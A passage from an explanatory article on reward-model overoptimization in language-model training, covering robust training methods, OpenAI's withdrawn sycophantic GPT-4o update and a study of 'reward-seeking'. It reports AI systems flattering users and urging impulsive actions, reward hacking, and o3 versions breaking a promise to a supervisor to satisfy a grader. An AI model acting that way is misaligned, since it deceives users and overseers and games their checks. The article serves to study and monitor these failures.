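| Worst-case regret, with δ growing | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Most of the cautious methods therefore did worse than ordinary training. Even the regret method reached only 1.17 in a simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response. The regret method's advantage depends on careful tuning, and the researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the settings. A developer without one would need human ratings instead.

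### Discounting pushes that could easily reverse

Ono and colleagues estimate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would reverse the update's effect on that response. They then give less weight to responses for which a small change would flip the sign.

A typical reward model calculates a response's score as w · h + b, where h is a list of features of the response, w a list of weights and b a constant. If h̄ is the average of the features over a group of responses to the same prompt, response j has the advantage

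A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

Changing the weights by v changes this advantage by v · (h_j − h̄), which is at most ‖v‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖ in size. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

A change to the reward model's weights cannot flip an advantage's sign if it is smaller than Δ_j, the *certified sign-preservation radius*. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the amount of error in the weights that the developer wants to guard against.

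Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5. The first is fairly typical, with features at a distance of 1 from its group's average, while the second is unusual, at a distance of 5. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first response's advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second's becomes −0.5, so the update makes the second response less likely.

The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's response to one written by a person.

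| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training (Dr. GRPO) | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
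| Qwen2.5-3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gain was very large for Pythia-1B, where the reward model's accuracy stayed near 60% instead of falling toward 50%. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would not have matched this gain. But on summaries by Qwen2.5-1.5B, SignCert-PO was no better than ordinary training, and a method that discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data reached 78.3%.

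The method adds almost nothing to the training time and doesn't need the reward model's data, so it is easy to try. It still needs a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very small. Its benefit shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

The discount can reverse many updates. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a fixed share of responses, 40% for Pythia-1B, falls below it. An excellent but unusual response may be among them. The reversal works in both directions, so an unusual response that scores slightly below average may become more likely.

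The radius also measures how stable a reward model's verdict is, and a stable verdict can still be wrong. The reward model did agree with the gold model more often on responses with larger radii. But a bias towards lists, learned from thousands of comparisons, could also have a large radius and be discounted very little.

### Revising the criteria during training

EvoRS revises a reward model's written criteria as new faults appear. Every five training steps, a language model examines recent responses and how they earned their scores, then proposes several changes to the scoring system. EvoRS tests the proposals and the current version on the same responses, and adopts the best proposal if it beats the current version.

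The changes can affect both the criteria and how they turn into scores. If a policy starts to invent statistics, adding "claims are supported" to a list of qualities may hardly lower the score of an otherwise polished answer. A separate penalty for unsupported figures can lower it much more.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, with three language models judging the results.

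| Scoring system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

Fixed criteria and EvoRS differ by less than a point on writing but by nearly 6 points on role-play, where using the final scoring system from the start lost almost all of the benefit. A scoring system that suits a late policy apparently doesn't suit an early one, perhaps because the two policies make different mistakes. With the larger Qwen3-8B, EvoRS gained only 1.8 points on role-play over the starting policy.

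EvoRS also reduced reward hacking. An audit that the scoring system had no access to found known hacking patterns in 7.7% of the writing policy's responses before training, 13.8% after training with fixed criteria and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

But a language model proposed the changes and other language models judged the outcome, so the experiments don't show whether the scoring system moved closer to what people want. It could gradually shift toward whatever the designer model tends to favor. Someone with authority over the criteria should approve each change. Developers should also rescore a fixed set of responses after each change, because rewards from different scoring systems aren't comparable, and a rising reward curve may only mean that the new system gives higher scores.

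A team with the budget for new human comparisons should generally start by collecting them, because the other remedies add no human judgements of the new responses. SignCert-PO takes little enough compute to try alongside retraining, particularly when the reward model has little training data.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

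OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

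A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers the main signal by 0.5 points and raises the user-rating signal by 1 point. If the weights are 90% and 10%, flattery costs a response 0.35 points. If they are 60% and 40%, it gains 0.1 points, so training starts to encourage it, even though neither signal has changed its verdict. (OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights.)

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests of maths, coding, chat and general usefulness, and in an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to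 launch the update.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to use as a reward signal.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

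OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, let volunteers try some models early and describe known limitations when announcing updates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

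Retraining on fresh thumbs-up ratings would not have solved this problem, because the new ratings would also favour agreement with users. Several reward models trained on those ratings would probably have given similar scores, so comparing them would probably not have revealed the problem. OpenAI needed to give more weight to a different judgement, such as the one its expert testers had already given.

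### When the policy learns to predict the scorer

A policy usually exploits a scoring error after happening to produce a response that benefits from it, but it can also learn to work out what the scorer rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, which can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor, and acts on what it takes the grader to reward. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but visible metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

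Reward-seeking is hard to measure by describing a grader in the prompt, because models may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction their graders reward, the more reward-seeking the model is.

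The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they described only a grader that likes a certain coding style, a helpful model might reasonably infer that users like it too. As a check, the researchers also trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party.

They then tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

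| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader on neutral choices of coding style also grew during training, while its behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests was also more reward-seeking than the original. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

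Training favours this behaviour because a policy that gives the highest-scoring response never gets less reward than one that gives the response people would like best. If a score is the human judgement plus an error, the two policies give the same response and get the same reward unless the error changes which response ranks first, in which case the policy that follows the score gets more. A more accurate scorer leaves fewer prompts on which the policies differ, but it doesn't make training favour the policy that follows human judgement.

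A reward-seeking policy may also exploit errors in the reward model without having been reinforced for doing so. If it has learned that graders reward confident summaries, it can add them to its answers on a new kind of task from the start. The reward model would then become outdated faster than it does with a policy that has to discover each error by chance.

This evidence comes mainly from coding, where graders are often automatic tests, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in policies trained against models of human preference. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get, but Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training may not remove the behaviour, because a reward-seeking policy can score well by learning what the safety grader rewards.

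Developers should keep grading scripts and scoring metadata out of the policy's reach and read its reasoning for references to graders. A model can act on what it has learned about a grader without writing it down, so a lack of such references doesn't prove that the grader isn't influencing it. A monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. Developers can also collect prompts on which people and the reward model disagree and check whether the policy's responses increasingly match the reward model's preferences.

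### Signs to watch during training

If proxy reward keeps rising while people's ratings stall, developers should pause training and read the responses with the largest positive advantages, because the updates are reinforcing those responses. If the responses share a fault, developers should have people compare several hundred of the policy's current responses, add the results to the old data and retrain the reward model. Training should then restart from the original policy or from a version saved before the ratings stalled. If the responses look good and differ only in small ways, the policy may be near the limit of what raters can distinguish, and better-informed raters may be more useful than additional comparisons.

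Longer responses are a common warning sign. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLOO training made Qwen2.5-3B's responses 43% longer. To check whether the added length is useful, a developer can shorten about 100 responses without removing anything important and ask people to compare the two versions. If people like the short versions at least as much but the reward model scores the long ones higher, the developer should add those pairs to its training data. A fixed length penalty is quicker, but it also penalises answers that need to be long.

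Signs that a policy's style is narrowing include repeated openings, the same layout for unrelated questions and nearly identical responses to one prompt. Some narrowing is harmless, for example on questions with one short answer. On open-ended prompts, the developer should promptly go back to a more varied version of the policy and strengthen the KL penalty, because lost variety is hard to restore even with a better reward model. If the reward model gives the repeated style high scores, the developer should also train it on comparisons in which a different style is better.

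A second reward model can help identify which responses people should check. It should be built on a different language model, preferably trained on different people's judgements, and it can score a sample of responses without being used in training. Some gap between the two models' scores is normal. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the proxy reward had risen more than twice as much as the gold reward when GRPO's policy was at its best. When the second model's rewards start to fall, or the two models increasingly disagree about which response to a prompt is better, people should judge the pairs with the largest disagreements. If they agree with the second model, the training reward model should be trained on those pairs. Otherwise, the run can continue and the second model should be retrained.
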